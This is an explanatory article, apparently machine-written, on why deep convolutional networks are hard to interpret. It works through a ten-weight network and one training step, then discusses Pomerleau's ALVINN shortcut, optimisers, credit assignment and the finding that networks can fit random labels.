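# The black-box problem in deep convolutional networks

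## What a convolutional network computes and why it is called a black box

A convolutional neural network (ConvNet or CNN) is a computer program that interprets images by passing them through a series of layers. Each layer detects small patterns in the output of the layer before it. Programmers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but they do not write the patterns, which depend on numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them in many thousands of small steps until the network correctly labels most of a large collection of images that people have already labelled.

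Convolutional networks date from the 1980s and became the standard tool of computer vision after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a contest with AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorted photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes far more accurately than its rivals. Their adoption brought the black-box problem. The people who build such a network can look up every number in it, but they often cannot explain in ordinary terms why it gave a particular photograph a particular label, so it is hard to predict when the network will go wrong.

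### A network with ten weights

A very small network can illustrate the calculation. It must decide whether a 3×3 image contains a vertical line. The image below has ones (bright pixels) in the left column and zeros (dark pixels) elsewhere, so its label is 1, for "vertical". A label of 0 would mean "not vertical".

```
image        filter A         filter B

1  0  0      0.5  -0.5        0.4   0
1  0  0      0.5  -0.5        0     0
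1  0  0
```

A filter is a small grid of weights that the program applies at every position of its input. The program lays filter A over the top-left 2×2 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds the products, which gives 0.5×1 − 0.5×0 + 0.5×1 − 0.5×0 = 1. One step to the right, all four pixels are dark, so the sum is 0. The two positions in the lower half also give 1 and 0. Filter B gives 0.4 and 0 in both halves.

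Each sum then goes through the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The result is the activation at that position, and the grid of four activations is the filter's feature map. A filter and its feature map make up one unit. The two units here form a hidden layer, so named because it lies between the image and the output.

This image produces no negative sums, so ReLU changes nothing. If the line were in the middle column, filter A would give −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and without ReLU the two would cancel. ReLU also makes it useful to stack layers, because without such a step between them, any number of convolutional layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of the pixels.

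Next comes pooling, which summarises a feature map in fewer numbers. This network averages all four positions, which gives 0.5 for filter A and 0.2 for filter B. Two output weights, 1 and −1, combine the averages into an output score:

s = 1×0.5 + (−1)×0.2 = 0.3

The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. With a score of 0.3, the network gives the right answer, but with a probability of only 0.574.

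Filter A is easy to interpret from its weights, which produce a positive sum where the left side of a patch is brighter than the right. Filter B is harder to interpret. It picks up the brightness of the top-left pixel of each patch, and its output weight makes that brightness count against "vertical". Running the network on all six straight lines that fit in the image makes the reason clearer.

| Line in the image | Average of A | Average of B | Score | Probability of "vertical" |
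|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left column | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| Middle column | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| Right column | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Top row | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.450 |
| Middle row | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.450 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Filter B subtracts 0.2 from the score of most lines, whatever their direction, and only a response from filter A can offset this. The subtraction puts two of the horizontal lines below 0.5. The network also has a fault in how it handles a line in the right column, which scores exactly 0.5 because filter A responds only when a dark pixel lies to the right of a bright one, and the image ends at that column. With only ten weights to check, anyone can find this by hand in a few minutes.

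### The size of real networks

Larger networks repeat the same steps. A colour photograph is three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, so each filter in the first hidden layer has a sheet of weights for each grid. Filters in each later layer slide over the feature maps of the layer before. The network outputs one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing e^(score) for each class by the sum of e^(score) over all classes. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of networks, the ResNets, that otherwise end as the small network does, with an average over each feature map and then a single layer of output weights.

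The weight counts for ResNet-50 and its successor ConvNeXt below come from Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*.

| Network | Year | Layers with weights | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small network above | – | 2 | 10 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | about 60 million |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 50 | 25.6 million |
| ConvNeXt-T (smallest) | 2022 | 18 blocks of 3, plus a few | 28.6 million |
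| ConvNeXt-XL (largest) | 2022 | 36 blocks of 3, plus a few | 350.2 million |

AlexNet has more weights than ResNet-50 despite having far fewer layers, because most of its weights are in its last three layers, where every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The number of multiplications per image has also grown, from 34 in the small network, not counting the averaging and the final probability, to about 3.8 billion in ResNet-50.

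Designers of these networks often know that something works before they know why. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one, even on the images it had trained on. On new images, the 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.5 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent for the 18-layer one. They fixed this by adding the input of each block of layers to its output, which reduced the 34-layer network's error rate to 25.0 per cent. They conjectured that slow convergence had caused the problem, but left the question for later study. Liu and colleagues developed ConvNeXt in a similar way, changing a ResNet-50 one design choice at a time and measuring accuracy after each change. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1 to 82.0 per cent, and part of the gain came from removing most of the ReLU-like steps.

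By then convolutional networks had a strong competitor in the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Liu and colleagues showed that a purely convolutional design could perform as well. Their largest model reached 87.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.3 for the best version of Swin, a leading transformer. Transformers have still replaced convolutional networks in much of general-purpose vision. Convolutional networks remain common in 2026 in the analysis of medical scans and in object detectors that run on cameras and phones. The efficiency of a sliding filter matters in these uses, since the computation needed to relate every patch to every other grows with the square of the number of patches.

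### What is missing when nothing is hidden

Anyone with the weights file for ConvNeXt-XL, a convolutional network, can print all 350 million numbers in it and every activation that a given image produces. In ordinary usage, a black box is a device that an observer can study only through its inputs and outputs, so a convolutional network is not a black box in that sense to someone who has its weights. Some companies keep their weights secret, but that is a separate problem, which publishing the weights would solve.

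Training can also be recorded in full. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their networks for up to 600,000 steps. For ResNet-50, that comes to about 15 trillion changes to individual weights. At four bytes each, they would take up about 60 terabytes, which an ordinary data centre can store. The difficulty is in interpreting the numbers, and this involves three different questions that are often confused.

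We can always identify the rule that changed a weight during training. A program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Backpropagation carries this calculation back through the layers, and anyone with the logged data can repeat the arithmetic.

Another question is what the change was for. An answer would be a rationale, meaning a statement in human terms of what the change contributes to the task, such as "this made filter A respond more strongly to the edge of a bright line". The training rule contains no such statement because it is written in terms of the loss and the weights and has no term for edges or lines.

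Another question is why the finished network classified this image as it did. For the small network, a fair answer is that filter A found an edge, which added 0.5, and filter B subtracted 0.2. A printout of all 34 multiplications would also be an answer of sorts, and a reader could summarize it in that sentence. For ResNet-50, the printout would run to billions of lines, and nobody has a general method for summarizing it.

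Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A complete log of weight changes, with the formula for each, contains no rationale for any of them. It is also sometimes possible to explain a classification without knowing anything about training. The small network, for example, was never trained, and its weights are round numbers chosen to keep the sums easy.

### Pomerleau's van

Dean Pomerleau encountered all three questions in the early 1990s while working on self-driving vehicles. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, he built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which used camera images to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van, and later the sturdier Navlab II. The network was not convolutional. It reduced each image to 960 pixels, and each of its four or five hidden units had a separate weight for every pixel. Its thirty output units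 represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. In the lecture slides *ALVINN*, Waibel counts 3,994 weights for the version with four hidden units. To train the network, Pomerleau had a person drive for a few minutes while backpropagation adjusted the weights to match the driver's steering.

In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) describes a network that he trained on two miles of a four-lane divided highway. It drove by itself for about four miles, swerving slightly when other cars passed, until it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge. The vehicle then swerved violently and the safety driver had to take over.

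To find out why, Pomerleau drew the weights of each hidden unit as a picture, with one square per pixel. The large weights were in the upper corners, and the middle and bottom of the image, where most of the road was, had little influence. Throughout the training drive, grass to the left of the road had appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left of the image. The further left the vehicle strayed, the larger the triangle grew, and the more the driver steered right. The size of the triangle was therefore an excellent guide to steering, as long as there was grass. On 32 test images in which a guardrail appeared on the left, the network's average steering error was more than double its error on the full test set of 180.

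In hindsight, this explained a great many of the weight changes. They had made the network steer by the grass, which nobody had intended. Later researchers would call the grass a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in use.

Pomerleau's next experiments matter as much as his diagnosis, because an explanation like this can fit the facts and still be wrong. He first tried the usual remedy of adding random speckle to the training images, but the steering got worse because the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. He then altered the images based on his explanation. In three out of four presentations, the program recoloured an existing region or inserted an artificial one, usually towards the upper corners, so that what appeared there was no longer a reliable guide. The corner weights shrank, and steering error on the guardrail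 images fell to about the level of the whole test set. The retrained network crossed the same bridge and went on for 21.2 miles, until a change in the width of the road disrupted its steering. Because the alterations disturbed everything near the edges of the image, the result is better evidence that the first network depended on the roadside in general than that it depended on grass in particular.

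The story is better known from Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a reprint of a 2016 *Nature* feature, which sets it in a Humvee on city streets. The thesis is the first-hand account and sets it on the highway. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports another case besides the bridge. A network drove well along a dirt road with a ditch on its right, but weaved on the way back, when the ditch was on its left. Its hidden units contained strong detectors for the ditch and only weak ones for the road.

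Pomerleau concluded that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and for ALVINN this claim was justified, within limits. One hidden unit, from a network trained on roads of varying width, looked like a detector for the left edge of the road, but it also had some large weights at the far right of the image that puzzled him and did not fit this interpretation. He wrote that such pictures of the weights gave only a rough explanation of what a unit did. For a more detailed explanation, he had to vary the position and angle of the road systematically and record how each unit responded.

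He could also view each hidden unit's weights as a picture, because every hidden unit in ALVINN took its input directly from the camera image. In a deep convolutional network such as ResNet-50, only the first layer does. A single 3×3 filter in the last group of layers spans 512 feature maps and has 4,608 weights, more than the entire four-unit version of ALVINN, and none of them applies to a pixel. To explain what that filter detects, one would first have to explain what the 512 units before it detect.

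## How one training step changes the hidden layers

A training step changes all the weights in a network at once, and a program works out the changes in two passes. The forward pass runs an image through the layers to get an answer and its loss. The backward pass, or backpropagation, then finds the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change with each weight.

The network with ten weights is small enough to follow through a whole step. The training image is the one with a bright left column, labeled 1 for "vertical". The forward pass gives a score of 0.3 and a probability of 0.574.

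### The loss and the output error

Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss. For one image, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label:

L = −ln(0.574) = 0.554

A probability of 1 for the correct label gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so a confident mistake gives a much larger loss than a hesitant one. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (Boué, 2018) derives the logarithm from the aim of making the correct labels as probable as possible. If the images are independent, the joint probability of the correct labels is a product, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum with one term per image.

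The program first finds how fast the loss changes with the score. For cross-entropy combined with the logistic function, the calculus reduces to a subtraction of the label y from the probability p:

δ = ∂L/∂s = p − y = 0.574 − 1 = −0.426

This is the output error. It is negative because a higher score would lower the loss. Raising the score from 0.3 to 0.31, for example, lowers the loss by about 0.004. A network with 1,000 classes has 1,000 output errors, and each is again the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

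### From the output back to the filters

The training step first computes the gradients for the output weights. Each weight multiplies the average of a feature map, so its gradient is the output error times that average. The gradient is −0.426×0.5 = −0.213 for filter A's output weight and −0.426×0.2 = −0.085 for filter B's.

The weights in the hidden layer are harder, because the training data contain no correct answer for a hidden unit. The chain rule of calculus gets round this. If a weight affects an activation and the activation affects the loss, the rates multiply. For an activation j in any hidden layer, the calculation has three lines:

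```
error arriving at j:       e_j = sum over k of (w_kj × δ_k)
error before the ReLU:     δ_j = e_j × (slope of the ReLU at z_j)
gradient of a weight:      ∂L/∂w_ji = δ_j × a_i
```

Here k runs over every unit in the next layer that uses activation j, and w_kj is the weight connecting j to k. z_j is the sum that went into the ReLU, and a_i is the pixel or earlier activation that the weight w_ji multiplies. Computing δ_j requires every δ_k, so the program works from the last layer to the first.

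Versions of this procedure appeared in control theory in the 1960s, and the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970. It became the standard way to train neural networks after *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that it could produce useful hidden units that nobody had designed. The paper's equations have the same form as the three lines above, with a smooth S-shaped function in place of the ReLU.

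In the small network, the calculation goes as follows.

| Stage | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the average (output error × output weight) | −0.426 | 0.426 |
| Error at each of the four positions | −0.106 | 0.106 |
| After the ReLU, the two left-hand positions | −0.106 | 0.106 |
| After the ReLU, the two right-hand positions | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of each left-hand weight | −0.213 | 0.213 |
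| Gradient of each right-hand weight | 0 | 0 |

The errors for A and B have opposite signs because their output weights are 1 and −1. Average pooling gives each of the four positions a quarter of the error. Many networks instead use max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each region, so the whole error goes back to the position that produced it.

ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so it either passes the error on unchanged or stops it. At exactly zero the slope is undefined, and most programs use 0. Both filters gave positive sums at the two left-hand positions and zero at the other two, so the error passes back only through the left-hand positions.

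Finally, the program turns these errors into gradients for the filter weights. Each weight was used at all four positions, so changing it would affect the loss through all four, and its gradient is the sum of those effects. For the top-left weight of filter A, the pixels beneath it at the four positions were 1, 0, 1 and 0, which gives

−0.106×1 + 0×0 − 0.106×1 + 0×0 = −0.213

where the two products of −0.10639 add up to −0.21278 before rounding. In general, for the weight in row i and column j of a filter,

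∂L/∂w(i, j) = sum over all positions (r, c) of δ(r, c) × x(r + i, c + j)

where x is the filter's input. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, describe the same rule as a small change to ordinary backpropagation. The program computes a gradient for every connection as if each had its own weight, then adds up the ones that share a weight.

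The gradient of a filter weight is a sum of products, one for each position the filter covers in each image. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes one of the first convolutional networks to learn all its filters by backpropagation. It was trained to read postcodes, and each filter in its first layer covered 576 positions. A first-layer filter in ResNet-50 covers 12,544, so with 256 images in a batch, the gradient of one weight is the sum of about 3.2 million products. The positions and images that mattered most cannot be identified from the sum alone.

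Errors combine in a similar way when they pass backward between hidden layers. An activation feeding a 3×3 convolution with 512 filters, as in the last group of layers in ResNet-50, normally affects nine positions in each of 512 feature maps. Its error is therefore a sum of 4,608 terms, one for each affected position.

Backpropagation is popular because it finds the whole gradient with a forward and a backward pass, which together take only about as much computation as two runs of the network. The obvious alternative, changing one weight slightly at a time and rerunning the network, takes 44,878 runs for the small digit-reading network that Boué uses as an example. Backpropagation does require the computer to keep the activations from the forward pass in memory, because the third line of the chain rule uses them.

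### The update and its side effects

The simplest update rule subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a number called the learning rate, from each weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 1, which is larger than usual but keeps the arithmetic easy, the ten weights change like this.

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A, top left and bottom left | 0.5 | −0.213 | 0.713 |
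| Filter A, top right and bottom right | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Filter B, top left | 0.4 | 0.213 | 0.187 |
| Filter B, bottom left | 0 | 0.213 | −0.213 |
| Filter B, top right and bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output weight for filter A | 1 | −0.213 | 1.213 |
| Output weight for filter B | −1 | −0.085 | −0.915 |

On the same image, filter A now gives 1.426 at each left-hand position, for an average of 0.713. Filter B gives 0.187 − 0.213 = −0.026, which ReLU replaces with zero, so this unit no longer affects the answer. The score is 1.213×0.713 = 0.864, the probability is 0.704 and the loss is 0.352.

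The loss fell by 0.203. The fall predicted from the gradient alone was 0.234, the sum of the squares of the gradient's ten entries. The two differ because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the slope changes as the weights move. With a small learning rate, the prediction stays close to the actual fall.

The step also changed the network's answers for images that weren't used to compute it. The last column of the next table shows the result of starting again from the original weights and taking one step with the average gradient of all six lines.

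| Line in the image | Before | After a step on the left column | After a step on all six lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left column | 0.574 | 0.704 | 0.609 |
| Middle column | 0.574 | 0.704 | 0.600 |
| Right column | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.491 |
| Top row | 0.450 | 0.511 | 0.450 |
| Middle row | 0.450 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Bottom row | 0.500 | 0.532 | 0.509 |

After the step on the left column alone, the network labels all three horizontal lines as vertical because of a change in filter A. Where this filter responded to the training image, the pixels under its right-hand weights were dark, so those weights had a gradient of zero and stayed at −0.5 while the left-hand weights rose. A horizontal line has bright pixels under both sides of the filter, so the change raises the filter's output for such a line from 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to 0.713 − 0.5 = 0.213, which counts towards "vertical".

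The average loss over the six lines fell from 0.615 to 0.609, even though the number of lines on the correct side of 0.5 dropped from four to two. Training lowers the loss, and the number of correct answers usually rises as the loss falls, but not at every step.

Averaging over all six lines lowers the average loss slightly further, to 0.607, and keeps four lines on the correct side. It also makes the individual changes harder to interpret. For example, the left and middle columns would each lower the top-left weight of filter B by 0.213, the top and middle rows would each raise it by 0.225, and the other two lines would not change it. Because these changes nearly cancel, the averaged step raises the weight by only 0.004. A training log would show almost no change in the weight, even though four of the six images had a strong effect on it.

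### What a full training run adds

*Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) includes a typical current recipe for training ResNet-50 on ImageNet from random weights.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Passes through the training images (epochs) | 100 |
| Images in each batch | 256 |
| Optimiser | gradient descent with momentum 0.9 |
| Learning rate | starts at 0.1, with a warm-up and later reductions |
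| Weight decay | 0.0001 |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 |
| Augmentation | random 224×224 crops and left-right flips |

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so this comes to roughly 500,000 steps. Nearly every setting makes an update depend on more than the image and label in the worked example.

A batch of 256 images is a small random sample of the training set, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient for the whole set. Each update depends partly on what the images have in common and partly on which ones the program happened to draw. The noise does little harm to training. LeCun and colleagues changed the weights after every image and found that the weights wander around an average path. Even so, they usually reach a good solution much faster than with the full gradient, because large training sets contain many similar images.

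Momentum carries part of each update over into the next. In the form that Rumelhart and colleagues used,

change now = −learning rate × gradient + 0.9 × previous change

Each gradient therefore keeps changing the weight for many steps after its batch was processed, and its influence shrinks by a tenth at every step. If successive gradients are about equal, the current batch accounts for only a tenth of the current change, and batches from seven or more steps ago account for nearly half. Finding the images behind one update would mean searching through several thousand.

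Many recipes replace this rule with Adam, an optimiser that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in the mid-2010s. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and it changes the weight by

−learning rate × m / √v

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the first step of training, after the usual correction for starting both averages at zero, this moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. In the small network, filter B's output weight would move as far as filter A's, although its gradient was less than half the size. Later on, a weight moves furthest when its gradients keep pointing the same way, however small they are. The size of an Adam update is therefore a poor guide to how much the weight matters to the loss.

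Adam rescales each stored number separately, so its update also depends on how the program stores a filter. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) compares two versions of ConvNeXt-T with filters up to 31×31. One stores each filter as a grid of weights and the other as a weighted sum of wave patterns, which can describe exactly the same filters. The wave version was more accurate on ImageNet at every learning rate in the comparison. Plain gradient descent would make the same change to the filter in both versions, provided the wave patterns are orthogonal and have unit length.

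The choice of optimiser also affects how accurate the network becomes. In *Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization* (2026), ResNet-50 reached 70.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with Adam, 71.2 with AdamW (a version that handles weight decay separately), and 73.3 with the paper's proposed optimiser. The labels and network design were the same each time, so some of what a trained network has learned comes from the update rule.

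Batch normalisation mixes information from the images in a batch before the loss is computed. ResNet-50 uses it after each convolution, subtracting the mean of a unit's outputs over the whole batch and dividing by their standard deviation. If one image in a batch of 256 changes, the mean changes, and so do the activations for the other 255. The backward formulas that Boué derives therefore contain sums over the batch. The gradient for one image depends on the other images, so no contribution comes from that image alone. ConvNeXt avoids this with layer normalisation, which takes its averages within a single image.

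Residual connections, the shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, give the error a second path back. The error passes both through the block's layers, where weights and ReLUs alter it, and through the shortcut, which leaves it unchanged. The two results are added at the block's input. This helps in deep networks, where an error that passes through many layers can shrink almost to nothing before it reaches the early filters. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, and the error can take either path at each one, so the gradient in the first layer is a sum over 2^16 = 65,536 routes.

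Data augmentation changes the training images. LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 randomly stretched, shifted and slanted digits to their 60,000 originals, which cut the error rate on new digits from 0.95 to 0.8 per cent. In the ResNet-50 recipe, each crop keeps about three-quarters of the resized photograph. The training step computes its update from that crop alone, even if most of the labelled object lies outside it.

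Some training procedures combine different photographs. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) applies either MixUp or CutMix to about half of its training batches. MixUp overlays two images, CutMix pastes part of one onto another, and both mix the labels in the same proportions as the images. A combined image might be labelled 70 per cent bottle and 30 per cent syringe, and the training step uses the output errors to move the network's prediction towards those proportions.

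Label smoothing alters the target in a similar way. With a smoothing value of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the label of the correct class becomes 0.9001 and every other label becomes 0.0001. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, its output error is about 0.09, and the update lowers that class's score. Some networks are trained without human labels. The ConvNeXt models in *DINOv3* (2025) learned to match a transformer with seven billion weights, so their errors measured how much their outputs differed from the transformer's.

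Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at every step, regardless of the images. In the ResNet-50 recipe, it removes 0.001 per cent of a weight's value per step at the starting learning rate. Momentum usually multiplies that by about ten, so a weight with no other gradient would lose about 40 per cent of its value in one pass through ImageNet. Rumelhart and colleagues used a much stronger decay, 0.2 per cent per update, to make their finished network easier to interpret. After long training, the decay balanced the push from the gradient, so only weights that helped reduce the error stayed large.

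The number of steps also matters, since each step starts from the weights left by the earlier ones. The initial weights and the choice of images for each batch are random, so two runs with the same settings produce different networks. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), which trained ResNet-50 to identify animals, therefore uses three random seeds for each experiment. Learning rates also fall during training, often to a small fraction of their starting value, so the same gradient changes the weights much less near the end than near the beginning.

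More training steps can make a network worse. When the waste classifiers trained for longer than planned, the validation score of ConvNeXt-T fell from about 93 to 89 per cent by epoch 80, probably because the network was memorising the particular objects in its training photographs. The final waste classifiers used a running average of the weights from many steps instead of the weights from the last step, so the tested weights did not come from any single update.

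### What the update formula contains

To repeat a training step of the ResNet-50 recipe to within small rounding differences, an engineer needs the weights, the cropped images and the optimiser's running totals from just before that step. The engineer can then trace each weight change back to the output errors, the activations, the weights in later layers and the momentum from earlier batches. It is harder to say whether it makes sense to explain the parts of such an update separately.

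None of these quantities is a rationale for the change. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that a task specifies only the desired outputs, so the training procedure has to determine what the hidden units represent. They trained a network with two hidden units to tell whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical. Training took 1,425 updates, each based on all 64 possible rows. In the finished network, the weights on either side of the middle were equal in size and opposite in sign. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so only a symmetrical row cancelled out in both units. Rumelhart and colleagues worked this out by studying the finished weights, since the updates contained no description of symmetry.

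The same approach did not explain everything in the 1989 postcode reader, which had only 2,578 independent weights. Le Cun and colleagues attributed about half of its errors on the test digits to faulty separation of neighbouring digits and another quarter to wrong labels. Some of the other misread digits were hard even for people to read. In a few cases, Le Cun and colleagues wrote, the network got the digit wrong "for no discernible reason".

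## Why the reason for a single weight change is hard to state

To explain a weight change recorded in a training log, an engineer has to separate that weight's contribution from those of all the other weights. This is already hard in the network with ten weights.

### Dependence on the other weights

When the small network trained on the left column, the top-left weight of filter B fell by 0.213. One explanation is that training weakened filter B because it counted against the right answer, "vertical", which it did only because its output weight was −1. If the output weight had been 1, with the same image, label and filter B, the score would have been 0.7 instead of 0.3 and the output error would have been −0.332. Training would then have raised the top-left weight by 0.166.

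Filter A's update would also change, even though filter A and its output weight would be the same as before. Its left-hand weights would rise by 0.166 instead of 0.213, because the network would give the right answer a higher probability, and this would reduce the output error, which is a factor in every gradient.

In ResNet-50, the error at one activation can depend on thousands of weights in the next layer, and the same training step changes those weights too. A correct explanation of why one weight rose would have to describe the later layers as they were at that step, and it might no longer be correct a few steps later.

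### Dividing the credit for a step

One way to measure what a weight change achieved is to make it alone and see how much the loss falls. Another is to make it after all the other changes and see how much further the loss falls. These methods give different answers for the training step in the left column.

| Part of the network | Fall in loss if only this part changes | Fall in loss if this part changes last |
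|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.085 | 0.084 |
| Filter B | 0.080 | 0.058 |
| Output weights | 0.051 | 0.047 |
| Sum | 0.216 | 0.189 |

The whole step lowers the loss by 0.203, which matches neither sum. The score rises by 0.564, more than the 0.536 total of the three separate rises, because filter A's larger response is multiplied by a larger output weight. But the loss curve flattens as the probability approaches 1, so each further rise in the score lowers the loss by less.

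Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, proposed a way to divide the change in loss among the weights so that the shares add up to the total. They split each training step into small increments, multiply each weight's movement in an increment by its gradient at that point, and add up the products. They compute the gradient over the whole training set, although the step used only a small batch, so they can find that a weight moved in a direction that raised the overall loss.

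They applied this to small networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In an average step, only 50.7 per cent of the weights in a 20-layer ResNet helped lower the loss, compared with between 50 and 58 per cent in the other networks. No group of weights made most of the helpful changes. A typical weight helped in about half of the steps and hurt in the other half, and in the ResNet weights reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average.

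Whole layers could also raise the loss over the course of training, as the first and last layers of the ResNet consistently did in ten runs. When Lan and colleagues froze the first layer at its random starting weights, it no longer raised the loss, but the other layers then lowered it less, and the network ended up no better. Freezing the last layer did improve training. They suspected that these layers lagged slightly behind the rest, so their changes suited an earlier state of the network.

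These runs left out weight decay, data augmentation and learning-rate reductions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a full ImageNet training setup. Even a perfect division of credit would measure only how much each weight contributed to the change in loss, not what it responded to. A weight in Pomerleau's steering network could receive the same large share of credit whether it responded to the grass or to the road.

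### What later steps overwrite

Averaging over a batch removes more of the reason, as when the six lines almost cancelled one another's effects on the top-left weight of filter B. Later steps then change the weight again. Weights reverse direction so often that the early steps might stop mattering. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested this on pairs of small convolutional networks. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits.

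After 10,000 of these shared steps, the two networks in each pair averaged 98.60 and 98.48 per cent accuracy across 20 pairs. They still differed internally, which Mutlu measured with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a method that checks whether the same images produce similar activations in two networks. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement, the difference was 0.153. In a separate run of five pairs, it was 0.190 after 50,000 shared steps, so it had not faded. The networks in a pair still gave different labels to nearly 3 per cent of the digits.

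According to *Dogs aren’t Cars*, when CKA is applied to images from many classes, it mostly measures whether both networks separate the classes, which any two accurate networks do. It may therefore understate the difference between the networks in each of Mutlu's pairs. Still, the two networks held nearly the same information about the digits. When Mutlu froze them and trained new output layers on their last hidden layer, with 500 examples of each digit, the accuracies differed by only 0.09 percentage points. The networks arranged this information differently, and part of the reason for each arrangement lay in steps that came tens of thousands of updates earlier.

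### Many weight settings for one function

Swapping filters A and B, along with their output weights, leaves the small network's score unchanged for every possible image. In general, the units of a hidden layer can be reordered without changing the network's output, provided their connections to the next layer move with them. A layer with 512 filters can be ordered in 512! ways, a number with 1,167 digits.

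ReLU allows another kind of exchange. Doubling a filter's weights doubles its activations, so if its output weight is halved at the same time, the network's answers stay the same. A training step, however, treats the two versions differently. Start with filter A doubled and its output weight cut to 0.5, and take the same step on the left column:

| | Original version | Rescaled version |
|---|---|---|
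| Probability of "vertical" before the step | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Change in each left-hand weight of filter A | 0.5 → 0.713 | 1 → 1.106 |
| Change in filter A's output weight | 1 → 1.213 | 0.5 → 0.926 |
| Probability of "vertical" after the step | 0.704 | 0.736 |

The two versions detected exactly the same things before the step, so what they detect cannot explain why their updates differ. In ResNet-50, a filter can similarly be rescaled without changing what the network detects, because the batch normalisation after it cancels any change in its overall scale.

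Random starting weights therefore lead each run to a different arrangement. It matters for a rationale whether the arrangements differ only in the order and scale of the units or the networks have learned different features. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet-type networks from different random starts. The networks' accuracies on ImageNet ranged only from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. For each unit in one network, they then looked for the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most closely over the validation images.

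Some units had a near-perfect counterpart, with a correlation close to 1, but for others the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3. A unit without a counterpart does not necessarily mean that the other network lacks the feature. Li and colleagues suggested, for example, that one network might use six filters to cover the variety of human faces while another used five, leaving one filter without a counterpart even though both networks handled faces equally well.

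Ten years later, *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) made a larger comparison, of ResNets and VGG networks (an older, plainer design), at the centre position of each feature map. It paired the units of two ResNet-50s one to one and found average correlations ranging from 0.79 in the best-matched layer to 0.23 in the worst. Agreement fell with depth.

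They also tested whether individual units matter, or only the layer as a whole. They mixed the units of one network with a random rotation, which preserves all the information in a layer but spreads each unit's response over many new units. This almost always worsened the one-to-one match between the two networks' units. Single units in independently trained networks therefore tend to respond to similar features, more than chance would produce.

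This gives some hope of stating reasons at the level of features. "This change strengthened a detector for horizontal edges" could hold in every run, even though the detector is the seventh filter in one network and the fortieth in another. Fewer such statements would hold across runs in the deeper layers. Kapoor and colleagues also found that nearly all the agreement between networks appeared in the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy levelled off. They concluded that this agreement comes largely from the images and network design that the runs share, not from the final solution to the task. Two networks with similar units may still solve the task in different ways.

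### The same rule fits random labels

A well-known experiment shows that the most direct rationale for a weight change, that it reduced the loss, explains little. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck", and then trained standard networks with the same settings as before.

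| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

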